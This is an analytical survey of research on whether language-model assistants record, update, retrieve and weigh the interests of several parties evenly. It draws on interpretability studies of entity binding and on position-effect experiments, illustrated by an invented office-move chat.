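# Do Language Models Track Some Parties' Interests More Reliably Than Others?

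## What it means to track a party's interests

Companies sell large language models as assistants that schedule meetings, draft contracts, summarise consultations and bargain over prices. Much of this work involves more than one person. An assistant that serves a team, or deals with a supplier for a customer, needs a correct and current picture of what each person wants, and it has to use that picture when it acts. Researchers have only recently begun to study whether models do this equally well for everyone. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe their paper, *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, as the first systematic study of assistants that answer to several users. Most other relevant evidence comes from related research, such as studies of how models recall facts from long texts or judge between two answers.

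In an invented example, Ana, Ben and Chloe work for a small firm that is moving office in March, and they share a chat with an assistant that will write the moving plan. Ana, then Ben, then Chloe each send it three requirements. Halfway through the conversation, Ben changes the earliest date he can move from 10 March to 20 March because the accounts he is finishing will take longer than he thought. The assistant then writes a plan with the move on the weekend of 14 and 15 March.

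| Person | Requirement | Does the plan meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Everyone out of the old office by 16 March | Yes |
| Ana | A weekend move | Yes |
| Ana | Her team of four sits together | Yes |
| Ben | A desk near a window | Yes |
| Ben | A lockable cabinet for client files | No |
| Ben | No move before 10 March, later changed to 20 March | No |
| Chloe | A step-free route to her desk | Yes |
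| Chloe | A quiet room for interviews | Yes |
| Chloe | Separate packing for her fabric samples | Yes |

Ben's new date clashes with Ana's deadline, so no plan could have met both. But the plan leaves out the cabinet, which clashes with nothing, even though the new office has several to spare.

Ana, Ben and Chloe are parties, meaning people or organisations whose interests are relevant to the task, whether or not the assistant takes instructions from them. They are also principals, because the assistant acts on their behalf and should follow their instructions. The removal firm is a party too. If the assistant negotiates the price with it, the firm is a counterparty, meaning someone the assistant deals with for its principals and whose interests may conflict with theirs.

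A party's interests include more than the table lists. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, asks Claude to attend to a principal's immediate desires and the final goals behind them, as well as the principal's unspoken standards, right to decide their own affairs, and wellbeing. Ben's immediate desire is a date. His final goal is a working desk until the accounts are done. Borrowing a desk in another building for a week would give him that and let Ana keep her deadline, but an assistant that tracked only the date would have no way to arrive at that plan.

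### Four steps at which Ben can lose out

Ben's date has to survive four steps between his messages and the finished plan.

To track a party's interests, the assistant first has to record them. When Ben writes, the assistant must link "no move before 10 March" to Ben, not to Ana or to no one. This is part of a wider skill that researchers call entity tracking, which means keeping a correct record of which facts belong to which person or thing as a text unfolds.

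The next step is updating. Ben's correction is a state change, an event in the text that makes an earlier fact out of date. His old sentence stays in the conversation, so the model has to treat 20 March as replacing 10 March even though it can read both.

Retrieval happens later, perhaps after thousands of words, when the model writes the line of the plan that sets the moving day. The model has to use Ben's date at that point, and it might fail to do so even if it recorded the date accurately.

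Weighing is the step at which the assistant, with 16 March and 20 March both available, settles who gives way.

These steps are a way to classify failures, and they may not correspond to separate parts of the model. A model has no separate record about Ben unless a developer builds one, and recording and retrieving may be hard to distinguish inside the network.

### Why the plan alone does not show the cause

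Recording, updating and retrieving together make up tracking: having a party's interests correctly available. Weighing concerns how much those interests count in the decision. Yang and colleagues write the problem of serving several users as an optimisation, which makes the difference exact. The assistant should choose the action $a$ with the highest total score

$$w_1 U_1(a) + w_2 U_2(a) + \dots + w_N U_N(a)$$

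$N$ is the number of users, and $U_i$ measures how well the action serves user $i$, given that user's private context and level of authority. The nonnegative priority weight $w_i$ comes from outside the model. Yang and colleagues also restrict the choice to actions that follow explicit rules about precedence and who may see what. In these terms, an assistant makes a tracking error when it has the wrong $U_i$ and a weighing error when it has the wrong $w_i$.

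For the date, suppose that meeting a requirement is worth 1 to the person who made it, and that the assistant must choose between an early move on 14 and 15 March and a late one a week afterwards. If the assistant has Ben's date right, the early plan scores $w_{Ana}$ and the late plan $w_{Ben}$, so the early plan wins only if Ana counts for more. If the assistant still works from 10 March, the early plan appears to suit both of them and scores $w_{Ana} + w_{Ben}$, against $w_{Ben}$ for the late plan. The early plan then wins for any positive $w_{Ana}$, however heavily Ben counts. Both cases can produce the same weekend, so a reader can't tell from the finished plan whether the assistant gave Ana more weight or had Ben's date wrong.

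The two faults need different repairs. An instruction to treat everyone equally might correct a skewed weight, but it would not correct an outdated date, because the early move appears to suit Ben according to that date. If the assistant considered Ben's current date and decided against it, it can tell him so and he can argue, but if it lost the date, there is no decision for him to contest.

The missing cabinet is slightly more informative. Including it would not have made the others worse off, so under the formula any positive weight on Ben's interests would have put it in the plan. Its absence therefore suggests a failure of tracking. This is fairly weak evidence, since real models do not maximise a formula, and it doesn't show whether the model failed to register the request or registered it but didn't use it in the plan. Asking the assistant afterwards what Ben needed is of limited help,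 because a correct answer shows that the model can recall the cabinet when a question names Ben, and the request for a moving plan may not have given it that cue.

### Why position and wording might matter

A model's context window is the largest number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it can take in at once. A model can lose information at this limit however skilled it is. ChatGPT truncates conversations that grow too long, according to the October 2025 edition of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave (OpenAI, 2025). Truncation favours keeping the newest and most relevant information, and users may not know which parts the model can still see. In a very long office chat, the model might no longer see Ana's opening message.

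Inside the window, a mechanism called attention sets how strongly each earlier token influences the computation of the next one. Attention strengths are different from the priority weights above, since a model can draw heavily on Ben's message and still rule against him.

Chat systems also label each message with a role, such as system, developer, user or assistant. The usual formats have a single user role, so Ana, Ben and Chloe would share it, and only the names in the text would distinguish them.

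A party can gain or lose through features of the text unrelated to the merits of its request. An order effect is a change in output caused only by where a party's material appears in the input, such as when the plan includes the cabinet if Ben writes first but not if he writes second. Primacy favours material at the start and recency favours material at the end, so Ben's first list, which is in the middle, has neither advantage. A frequency effect comes from how often the text mentions a party or position. For example, Ana's deadline might prevail because she repeated it in four messages. A salience effect comes from prominence through role, name, wording or detail. For example, Chloe's interviews might prevail if she described them in a vivid paragraph while Ben typed only "cabinet pls".

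Yang and colleagues suggest that because training for a single user supplies no rule for settling conflicts, models without an explicit one may favour assertive wording or frequent roles. They offer this conjecture about the cause as a reason to run tests. Any of these effects could work through either kind of fault. Repetition may make Ana's deadline easier to retrieve, or lead the model to give it more weight.

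### How developers rank the people involved

Unequal treatment is sometimes warranted. Suppose the firm has told the assistant that Ana, as office manager, sets the moving date. Favoring her deadline over Ben's date is then warranted if the assistant does it because of that rule, but not if it does it because she wrote first, even though the resulting plan is the same. If there is no such rule and the dates conflict, the assistant should probably raise the issue with the people concerned.

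The large developers publish rules of this kind. Askell and colleagues distinguish Claude's principals, whose instructions should carry weight, from people such as third parties in a conversation, whose interests should carry weight but whose instructions need not. The principals are Anthropic, operators (the businesses and individuals who build products on Claude) and users, trusted roughly in that order. Claude should treat an operator much like a fairly trusted manager, and a user like a fairly trusted adult member of the public. They add that this is "not a strict hierarchy", because users have some entitlements that operators cannot override, and an operator who asks for clearly harmful things loses trust.

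Claude is still meant to consider people outside the list. When it negotiates for someone, Askell and colleagues want it to be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing that side's interests. In this example, the removal firm would be the other side.

The 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec has a longer ranking, called the chain of command. Root rules come first, and no message can override them. System rules from OpenAI come next, then developers, then users, then guidelines, which context alone is enough to override. Quoted text and tool output carry no authority of their own. OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values on 29 October 2026, as it explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The ranking seems to have survived. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new edition with the old and found the hierarchy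 "fundamentally unchanged". One of the five values, care, covers third parties. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), it includes attention to the circumstances of those affected. Both companies concede that their models do not always behave as these documents describe, so the rankings are evidence of little beyond what the companies intend.

Neither ranking distinguishes Ana from Ben. Askell et al. assign trust by a person's role in the conversation, and all three colleagues are users. Operators may widen or restrict what users can do, so an operator could distinguish between them, for example with the firm's rule about Ana.

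Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, messages from all three colleagues carry user-level authority, and a later instruction supersedes an earlier one of equal authority that it contradicts. This is plainly right when one person changes their mind, and it is how Ben's date should be handled. When three people share a role, the result is strange because the rule favours whoever wrote last. If Chloe had asked for the same window desk after Ben did, a literal reading would give it to her. That recency effect would follow from a written rule, but "warranted" seems the wrong word for it, because OpenAI presumably wrote the rule for a single user who changes their mind. Newsroom America reports that the 2026 edition includes an updated chain of command, so the wording may have changed.

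Ben's standing also depends on how his words reach the model. If he types in the chat himself, he is a user. If Ana pastes in his email, Askell and colleagues want Claude to treat any instructions in it as information, and OpenAI's 2025 rules give such text no authority unless a higher-level instruction delegates some. This is a sensible defence against hostile text, but Ben wants the same things in both cases, and Ana presumably wants the plan to suit him. A model that applied the defence too broadly would ignore Ben's needs as well as his instructions.

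### What a ranking does not excuse

A ranking determines whose request prevails when two requests conflict. Yang and colleagues define precedence this way. Their rule bars the assistant from granting a junior person's request to a senior person's detriment, and it applies only when the two requests conflict. Including the cabinet conflicts with no one's request, so Ana's seniority doesn't matter here, and even an assistant that ranked Ben last would have had every reason to include it.

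The date does involve a conflict, but the assistant can't notice it without Ben's correct date. If it had 10 March on record instead, it would find no conflict and never apply the rule about Ana. It would still choose the weekend the rule prescribes, but only by luck, and it might well tell Ben that the plan suits him. It would also have no reason to look for the borrowed desk, though a party who loses on the main point can reasonably expect that kind of help.

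When a conversation outgrows the context window, an assistant has to drop something, and a ranking of the parties may be a decent guide to what. But nine requirements fit in a short paragraph, so keeping the junior person's three takes little room. If the assistant does have to drop something, it can say which part it no longer has so that Ben can repeat it.

An assistant needs to accurately track even the parties it owes no loyalty. The assistant owes the removal firm honesty but not advocacy. If it loses track of the fact that the firm has no crew on Sundays, it will still draw up a bad plan for Ana. The firm's availability limits which plans are possible, even if the formula gives the firm zero weight.

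## Evidence from inside models: how facts are attached to people

If the office chat contained only the line "The corner desks are for Ana, the cabinet is for Ben and the quiet room is for Chloe", and someone asked what Ben needs, almost any current model would answer correctly. Researchers who study the internals of open models know roughly how the models do this. Their findings also suggest that the answer becomes less reliable when the list is long, Ben is in the middle of it, or somebody has changed their mind.

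A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, often several dozen, each of which adds something to it. Within the layers, small components called attention heads compare a token's vector with those of earlier tokens and copy information from the ones that match. By the middle of the stack, the vector at "Ben" can therefore carry information about the cabinet as well as the name. Since heads copy only from earlier tokens, the vector at "cabinet" never contains anything about Ben, whose name comes later. The model computes its next word from the vector at the last token of the input.

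Most of the evidence comes from two methods, probing and patching. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a fact from the model's internal vectors, such as whether Ben has asked for a cabinet. If the probe succeeds, the vectors contain the fact in a readable form, but the model may not use it. In patching, researchers run the model on two texts, copy a vector from one run into the other, and see whether the answer changes. If it does, the model was using something in that vector.

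### Finding Ben by his place in the list

Researchers call the internal link between Ben and his cabinet a binding. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed that models build bindings from abstract tags. The model gives the first pair in a text one tag and the second pair another, regardless of the words. "Ben" and "cabinet" both carry the second tag, so when asked about Ben, the model looks for the item with the same tag. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2024) found a small part of the model's activations that mainly encodes an item's order in the list, and showed that it affects which items the model pairs up.

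Also in 2024, Nikhil Prakash and co-authors traced the route from question to answer in texts about objects in numbered boxes. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, describe that route as a relay of four groups of attention heads. With people in place of boxes, it would run like this:

1. At "Ben" in the list, heads in the early layers attend to the phrase about him and record its position, which is second.
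2. At "Ben" in the question, heads in the middle layers attend back to the earlier "Ben" and copy that position.
3. At the last token, other middle-layer heads fetch the position from the "Ben" in the question.
4. In later layers, heads at the last token use the position to attend to "cabinet", and they raise that word's score as the next word.

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3-70B stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink. In one story, for example, the first drink is beer, the second is coffee, and the right answer is coffee. A second story reverses the order of the characters and uses new drinks, so that the right answer is tea, the first drink in that story. The researchers copied the last token's vector from the second run into the first. Beyond layer 56, this changed the answer from coffee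 to tea. Between layers 34 and 52, it changed the answer to beer, which is correct for neither story. At that depth the vector evidently carried only something like "the first drink", which the model then looked up in the first story.

### Why the middle of a list is harder

With two or three people, position is enough to find the right one. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) used lists of up to 20 entries and found that models combine this positional mechanism with two others. The lexical mechanism uses the name in the question to find what the text attaches to that name. The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer that leads directly to the item. The model needs this pointer when the item comes before the name. If "cabinet" comes before "Ben", the vector at "cabinet" can't contain information about Ben, so the vector at "Ben" has to carry a pointer back to "cabinet".

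To tell the mechanisms apart, Gur-Arieh and colleagues built pairs of texts for which each mechanism leads to a different answer. An office version of such a pair needs a fourth colleague, Dev. In the first text, Ana needs the desk, Ben the cabinet, Chloe the quiet room and Dev the van, and the question is about Dev. In the second text, Ben needs the desk, Ana the quiet room, Chloe the cabinet and Dev the van, in that order, and the question is about Ana. The experimenter copies the last token's vector from the second run into the first run, just before the model retrieves its answer.

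| Mechanism | What the copied vector would carry | Answer to the first text |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second entry | Cabinet |
| Lexical | The entry for Ana | Desk |
| Reflexive | A pointer to "quiet room" | Quiet room |

In lists of 20, the positional mechanism almost entirely determined the answer for entries at the beginning and end, but it accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. Many of the remaining answers matched no mechanism exactly but were close to the position the vector indicated, as if the vector encoded position only roughly.

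Gur-Arieh and colleagues turned this into a formula for the score $Y_i$ that the model gives to the item at place $i$:

$$Y_i = w_{pos}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2) + w_{lex}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_{ref}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_R\}$$

The positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to places $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$, and the weights $w$ come from fitting the formula to the model's behaviour. The lexical and reflexive terms each add to the score of only one item, while the positional term is a bell curve that also adds to the scores of neighbouring items. The curve's width $\sigma$ is small at the start of the list, larger in the middle and smaller again towards the end. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the formula's predictions for the small model Gemma-2-2B scored about 0.95. A version that used only an exact position scored 0.44, lower than the 0.50 scored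 by treating every item as equally likely.

A model can still retrieve the right fact about the tenth person on a list of 20. These experiments set the mechanisms against each other, but in ordinary text they all point to the same item, and the model picks it consistently. For the tenth person, however, the model relies more on the lexical and reflexive mechanisms. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues put filler sentences between the entries, up to about 10,000 tokens in all, the lexical signal weakened and the positional signal nearly vanished for the first half of the list, except for the first entry. They suggest that this might explain why models often miss material in the middle of long inputs.

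If the same thing happens with people's requests, the model should tend to confuse Ben with whoever comes just before or after him. His cabinet might go to Ana or Chloe, but would rarely go to someone twelve places down. This should be easy to check in a real assistant's output. The general pattern held in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, but the lists contained each name and item only once. In a chat, Ben's name appears many times, so it is unclear what his position would be.

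Recall also gets worse as the number of facts grows. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, gave models a series of entities, each with one obligation, and asked for the obligation of one of them. They tested 29 open models with up to 12 billion parameters and measured each model's capacity as the number of entity-obligation pairs at which recall had fallen about halfway to chance. Capacities ranged from 3 to 24 pairs. In a closer study of models with up to 3 billion parameters, capacity grew with the parameter count $N$ roughly as $N^{0.82}$. Larger models did not always do better, though. The Pythia models, an older family, stayed between 3 and 6 pairs from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5's 7-billion-parameter model did worse than its 3-billion one. The nine requirements in the office chat would exceed the capacity of the weakest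 of these models. The curve can't be safely extrapolated to the far larger systems that companies now sell.

### The model keeps no running record

Someone taking minutes for the office move might keep a sheet with a line for each colleague and update it whenever their needs changed. Tang and colleagues tested whether models do anything similar. Their texts describe the contents of seven boxes, followed by up to twelve changes in which someone adds, removes or moves an object. Each text ends with an unfinished sentence about one box, such as "Box 1 contains the", which the model has to complete.

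At that last word, Tang and colleagues trained one set of probes to read the location of every object, and another to read only the contents of the box in question. In CodeLlama-13B, the probes for every object's location stayed below 0.3 accuracy on objects that the text mentioned, where guessing would give about 0.12. The probes for the one box reached nearly 0.9, where guessing would give about 0.5. Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern. The 0.9 somewhat overstates how well the probes work, because most objects are not in the box and a probe can score well by mostly answering "absent". The probes found 63% of the objects that were in the box, and 57% of their "present" answers were right.

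A failed probe is weak evidence on its own, since the information might be somewhere else or in a form that a simple classifier can't read. So Tang and colleagues also looked for a record inside the sentences that describe each change, where the probes did much worse, with only 13% of positive answers right. They also tested whether the model, once it reaches the question, works through the changes one by one in successive layers. If it did, the box's earlier contents should be readable in earlier layers than its final contents, but they were not. The model seems to leave the facts where they are in the text and gather the relevant ones all at once when the question identifies the box.

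Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They told four Gemma and Llama models, with 3 to 12 billion parameters, that two boxes had swapped contents. Patching the last token of the question had a stronger effect on the answer than patching the end of the swap sentence, where the effect should have been strongest if the models had rewritten their record at that point. The models appear to keep the original pairings and apply the swap when they look up the answer. In one Gemma model, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough to do this with 0.89 accuracy.

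If this holds for people's requests, the model never replaces "Ben, 10 March" with "Ben, 20 March" when Ben corrects the date. It has to choose between the two dates each time it writes something that depends on them. Updating and retrieving, which are separate steps in theory, would then happen together as the model writes, so it could get Ben's date right in one paragraph and wrong in the next.

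The cue may matter even more. In all these experiments the final question names the box, whereas an instruction to write a moving plan names nobody. The model may still easily recall the facts about Ben, because a plan for three people invites a line about each. But if it gathers facts about a person only when something prompts it to, it could leave out anyone it isn't prompted to consider. The box experiments can't show how often this happens.

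### How one person's withdrawal can remove another's request

When a text adds an object to a box, the model handles it in much the same steps as an object in the original description and uses the same kind of positional signal, but mostly different attention heads carry out the first two steps. The most troubling part of Tang and colleagues' findings is that removing an object works differently.

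They first compared texts with and without a removal. A removed object fell in the model's ranking of likely next words, as it should, but it also fell, by less, when the question was about a different box. Probing then found a "removed" signal at two places in the removal sentence, the word for the object and the label of the box. To see which one the model uses, they erased each in turn. The model named the removed object again when they erased the signal at the object, but erasing it at the box label had no effect. The signal the model uses therefore means something like "the jar is gone", when it should mean "the jar is gone from Box 2".

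This shortcut causes no errors in the original test texts because no object appears in more than one box. Tang and colleagues predicted three situations where it would fail and wrote 300 texts for each.

| Test | What happens in the text | Wrongly suppressed, 13B | Wrongly suppressed, 70B | Repaired, 13B | Repaired, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-op removal | Someone removes an object from a box that never held it. The question is about the box that does | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
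| Shared label | Two boxes hold the same kind of object, and someone removes it from one. The question is about the other | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Re-introduction | Someone removes an object and then puts it into another box. The question is about that box | 0.62 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.50 |

The last two columns give the share of failed cases in which erasing the tag at the object, in the single layer where this worked best, brought the object back. These results are good evidence that the tag caused most of the failures in the no-op and shared-label tests. In the re-introduction test, erasing the tag worked poorly in the 13B model, probably because that model also had to get the order of events right. The 70B model's 0.50 is based on a handful of failures.

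The shared-label test has a close counterpart in office planning. Suppose Ana and Ben each ask for a quiet room, and Ana then writes that she no longer needs hers. If the model marks "quiet room" as withdrawn without marking whose request it was, it also suppresses Ben's request, and the plan gives him no quiet room. The no-op test suggests that Ben could also lose a cabinet he asked for when Ana mentions that she doesn't need one, even though she never requested it. Both cases are predictions from the mechanism, since Tang and colleagues' texts contain no people with requests.

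If the prediction holds, people who want the same thing as several others would risk losing their request each time one of the others withdraws it. A person with an unusual request would be fairly safe, because nobody else is likely to withdraw the same thing. Seniority and eloquence would make no difference, unless senior people tend to phrase their requests in words that nobody else uses.

There is good reason to doubt that current assistants fail this often. The main experiments used three models with 2 to 70 billion parameters, and the failure tests covered only the two larger ones. Both are base models that continued a text without instructions or written reasoning, and they weren't very good at the task under those conditions. Llama-3.1-70B gave the exact contents of the box in only 26% to 56% of cases, depending on the number of changes. Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised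 this to between 57% and 91%, so some of the failures may have occurred because the prompt didn't make the task clear. The 70B model also did better than the smaller one on every failure test, but the two differ in training as well as size, so size may not explain the whole difference.

### What written reasoning changes

Many assistants now write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, which seems to help them a great deal in keeping track of facts that change. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, tested two small models that can work with or without reasoning, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. The models had to tidy up a set of files without touching any locked ones. Occasional messages reported that a file's lock had changed but didn't give its new state, so the model had to work that out from the history. Without reasoning, 22.8% of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete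 a file broke the rule. With reasoning, about 2% did. For Qwen3.5-9B, the rate fell from 15.2% without reasoning to between 3.4% and 4.8% with it.

The model has to reason again after the facts change. In one experiment, the model had correctly noted that a file was unlocked before a later message reported a change that locked it. When Qwen3-8B acted without new reasoning, it moved the locked file in 31 of 75 cases if its old notes were still in the prompt, and in 10 of 75 if they were not. With the notes still there, new reasoning reduced the 31 to 21, which is still a lot. An assistant that had written "Ben can move from 10 March" in its notes might also keep acting on the note after Ben corrects the date. Ben's case is easier because he states his new date outright, so the model doesn't have to infer it.

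Mouseli and Moayedi also replaced the models' own reasoning with an accurate table of every file's state, but this did not reproduce the benefit. For these two models at least, having the right facts was not enough to make them act on those facts. When the models were instead given reasoning written for a history that differed in one lock, they followed it even where it contradicted the history in the prompt. So written reasoning may make an assistant much better at keeping track of Ben's situation, but a mistake about him in the reasoning is likely to end up in the plan.

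### Facts that a model holds but does not use

The moving plan alone could not show whether the model failed to register Ben's cabinet or registered it but didn't use it. Researchers with access to the model's internals can sometimes tell. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) gave 16 open models eight entities with an obligation each, followed by 64 random tokens and a question about one of the entities. They then looked only at the wrong answers. In the 14 models that made enough mistakes to study, a probe of the internals still found the right obligation about 32% of the time on average, compared with 12.5% for guessing among the eight. The probe also gave a different obligation when the researchers changed only the entity they asked about.

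In eight of the models, Ravulapalli and colleagues then pushed the internal state towards whatever the probe had read, without giving the model the right answer. Accuracy rose by 0.168 on average, though the push also made some right answers wrong. So in at least some of these failures, the fact was present in the model but the model didn't use it. The same could be true of Ben's cabinet. If so, repeating the request just before the model writes the plan might be enough to get the cabinet into it. The study used one-word obligations and small models, the largest with 14 billion parameters.

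Probes can also recover facts about one person for longer than facts about another, without any sign that this affects the model's answer. In *Slot Machines* (Bogdan and Lindsey, 2026), a user described eight fictional characters to Qwen3-32B in four sentences each. While the model read about one character, probes could also recover the previous character's traits. The traits of earlier characters became harder to recover, except for the first character's, which remained recoverable deep into the text. When the user and the assistant took turns describing characters, the traits of the user's characters seemed to stay recoverable longer.

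It's unclear whether this gives an advantage to whoever comes first. Bogdan and Lindsey also tested how the model uses the copy of a character's traits that it carries forward into the next character's description. Changing that copy had virtually no effect on questions such as who the tall character was, for which the model relied on the original description. The copy did matter for questions about neighbours, such as who came after Alice or whether two adjacent characters had opposite traits. The test didn't cover the longer-lasting traces of the first character, so it doesn't show whether Ana's early message benefits from them.

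Bogdan and Lindsey's study also includes a rare comparison with large commercial models. They used sentences that attach facts about two people to one word, such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food", followed by a second sentence with the roles reversed for drinks. Qwen3-32B barely beat chance at identifying who did what with which item, and much larger open models often got it wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro were right most consistently. Most models were near perfect when each person had a separate sentence. Minutes and emails often compress facts this way ("Ana supports and Ben opposes the early date"), so the weakness would matter if it persisted. The newer models had largely overcome it, which is a reason not to assume that today's assistants share the faults of the models whose internals researchers can study.

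### Keeping several people's beliefs apart

An assistant that serves several people sometimes has to track what each of them knows. If Ana moves her deadline in a message that Ben can't see, a helpful assistant would take into account that Ben is still planning around the old one. Psychologists test this skill in children with stories in which one character leaves the room and another character moves an object while the first is away. The child has to say where the first character will look for it.

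Prakash and colleagues found that models handle simple stories of this kind with the same order-based lookups they use for other facts. When a story states that Bob can see what Carla does, the model forms an internal marker for that relation. When it answers a question about Bob's beliefs, it uses the marker to retrieve information about what Carla did. The marker seems to point to Carla's place in the order of characters, but the researchers couldn't be sure because each story had only two characters. They found similar mechanisms in models with up to 405 billion parameters. It remains unclear how well this works with three or more people when some can see only some of the others.

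The mechanism may not be specific to people. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) compares stories about a person who looks away with stories about a photograph that has gone out of date, and with computer code in which one variable either is or isn't an independent copy of another. In Qwen2.5-14B, largely the same attention heads registered that a belief, a photo or a copied variable no longer matched the current state of things. A separate set of heads, mostly in later layers, then retrieved either the old value or the new one. An adjustment derived from the photograph stories changed the model's answers about beliefs slightly more than one derived from the belief stories. Sahin and colleagues don't rule out that the model also does something specific to beliefs.

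If so, a model represents Ben's ignorance of the new deadline much as it represents an old copy of a file. This is efficient and may be all an assistant needs for this purpose, but it can also fail easily. Sahin and colleagues cite earlier work in which accuracy on stories designed to be difficult fell to 9% for GPT-4o and 0% for Llama-3.1-70B, both now old models.

One result comes closer to showing unequal tracking. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which Zhu and co-authors probed two models with about 7 billion parameters, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B, while they read stories about false beliefs. The models represented both the protagonist's belief and the view of a reader who knows everything. The representation of the all-knowing view was fairly stable across prompt wordings, but that of the protagonist's belief was much more sensitive, even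 to changes that should have made no difference. An assistant that reads the whole chat is in the position of the all-knowing reader, so it may represent what is true more stably than what Ben thinks is true. The experiment concerned beliefs about where things are, though, and a model might represent what people want more robustly, particularly when they have said so plainly.

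## Controlled tests of order, repetition and prominence

If models find people partly by their place in a list, they should have more trouble tracking someone mentioned in the middle of a long chat than someone mentioned at either end. Researchers can test this using only a model's answers, so they can include commercial models as well as open ones. The most useful tests have a known right answer, because a wrong reply is then a tracking error. A model that favours one of two conflicting claims, by contrast, may have tracked both and given one more weight.

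### Facts at the start, in the middle and at the end

A clean test of order changes the position of one fact and nothing else. *Mixing Matters* (2026) pairs each question with ten documents, only one of which contains the answer. Ten versions of the prompt differ only in that document's position. Primacy is the accuracy with the document at the start minus the accuracy with it in the middle, and recency is the accuracy with it at the end minus the accuracy with it in the middle. An eleventh prompt omits the document, to measure how often the model answers correctly without it. A twelfth contains only that document, to test whether the model can answer the question at all.

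The ten-document task comes from an experiment that Nelson Liu and co-authors published in 2023. They also asked models to look up a value by its label in a long list. On both tasks, accuracy was highest when the relevant item came at the very beginning or end, and lower when it came in the middle. According to *Self-Describing Structured Data with Dual-Layer Guidance* (2026), the pattern held for GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude-1.3 and two open models, MPT-30B and LongChat-13B.

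All four models are long obsolete, and newer ones have largely solved the simplest version of the problem, finding one stray sentence in a long text. *TimeStampEval* (2025) cites an OpenAI report that GPT-4.1 found such a sentence every time, wherever it appeared in a million-token input.

The weakness still appears in other tasks at much shorter lengths. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) tested nine recent models on school-level maths problems, each placed somewhere in about 8,000 tokens of other text. When the problems were in the middle, a Qwen model solved 4% of them, MiMo-v2-Flash 22% and Kimi k2.5 40%, though each figure is based on only 50 problems.

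### How the curve changes as the input grows

Several studies of long inputs failed to find the curve, which made it look like a quirk of particular models. Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, offer a better explanation. Studies that found it had used inputs of up to about 6,000 tokens, while one that did not had used about 100,000. Veseli and colleagues propose measuring an input by the share of the model's context window that it takes up:

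$$L_{rel} = \frac{L_{input}}{L_{max}}$$

They tested six open models whose windows hold between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens. Each input contained a short passage, for example about who was in which room or what was in which box, and irrelevant text filled the rest. The passage stood at the start, in the middle or at the end, and the inputs took up between 6% and 100% of the window. With $A$ for the accuracy at each position, the depth of the dip is

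$$(A_{first} - A_{middle}) + (A_{last} - A_{middle})$$

if both differences are positive, and zero otherwise.

All six models showed the dip in accuracy for passages in the middle when the input filled up to about half the window. The dip was deepest when the input filled about 38% of the window for questions that the passage answered directly, and about 25% for questions that needed some inference. When the input filled more than half the window, accuracy for passages at the start fell to the level of the middle or below it, while accuracy for passages at the end held up. In a full window, models generally did better the closer the passage was to the end.

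The same office chat could therefore disadvantage different people in different models. A chat of 5,000 words is roughly 6,500 tokens. It would fill about 80% of an 8,000-token window, and the model would be most likely to miss Ana's opening message. In a 128,000-token window it would fill about 5%, and the risk should shift to Ben's message in the middle. In a million-token window it would fill less than 1%, far below the smallest share that Veseli and colleagues tested, so their curve can't be relied on there.

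They also checked at which step position lowers accuracy. Each question that required inference was paired with one that asked only for a fact the inference depended on. Every question had two possible answers, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. When a model got the fact wrong, it answered the inference question correctly 35% to 52% of the time, depending on the model. When it got the fact right, it answered the inference question correctly 72% to 82% of the time, and position made much less difference, or almost none in some models.

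This suggests that position mostly affects whether the model finds a fact, and has less effect on how the model uses a fact it has found. If that carries over to the moving plan, an order effect would more often be a tracking error than a skewed weight. But the passages contained no competing interests, so the experiment doesn't rule out that order also affects weighing.

### Why models favour the ends

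In *Lost in the Middle*, Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) trained small models from scratch on lists of 64 nouns, so they had full control over what the models were trained on. They used two tasks from research on human memory, training models on each task alone and then on both together.

| Training task | What the model has to recall | Behaviour of the GPT-2 models |
|---|---|---|
| Free recall | The whole list, in any order | Near-perfect recall, usually starting with the first items |
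| Running span | The last few items, between one and seven | Better recall of items nearer the end |
| Both | The whole list, and separately its last few items | A U-shaped curve |

Even after training on both tasks, a Llama model with a billion parameters recalled the list almost perfectly, but it now tended to begin from either end.

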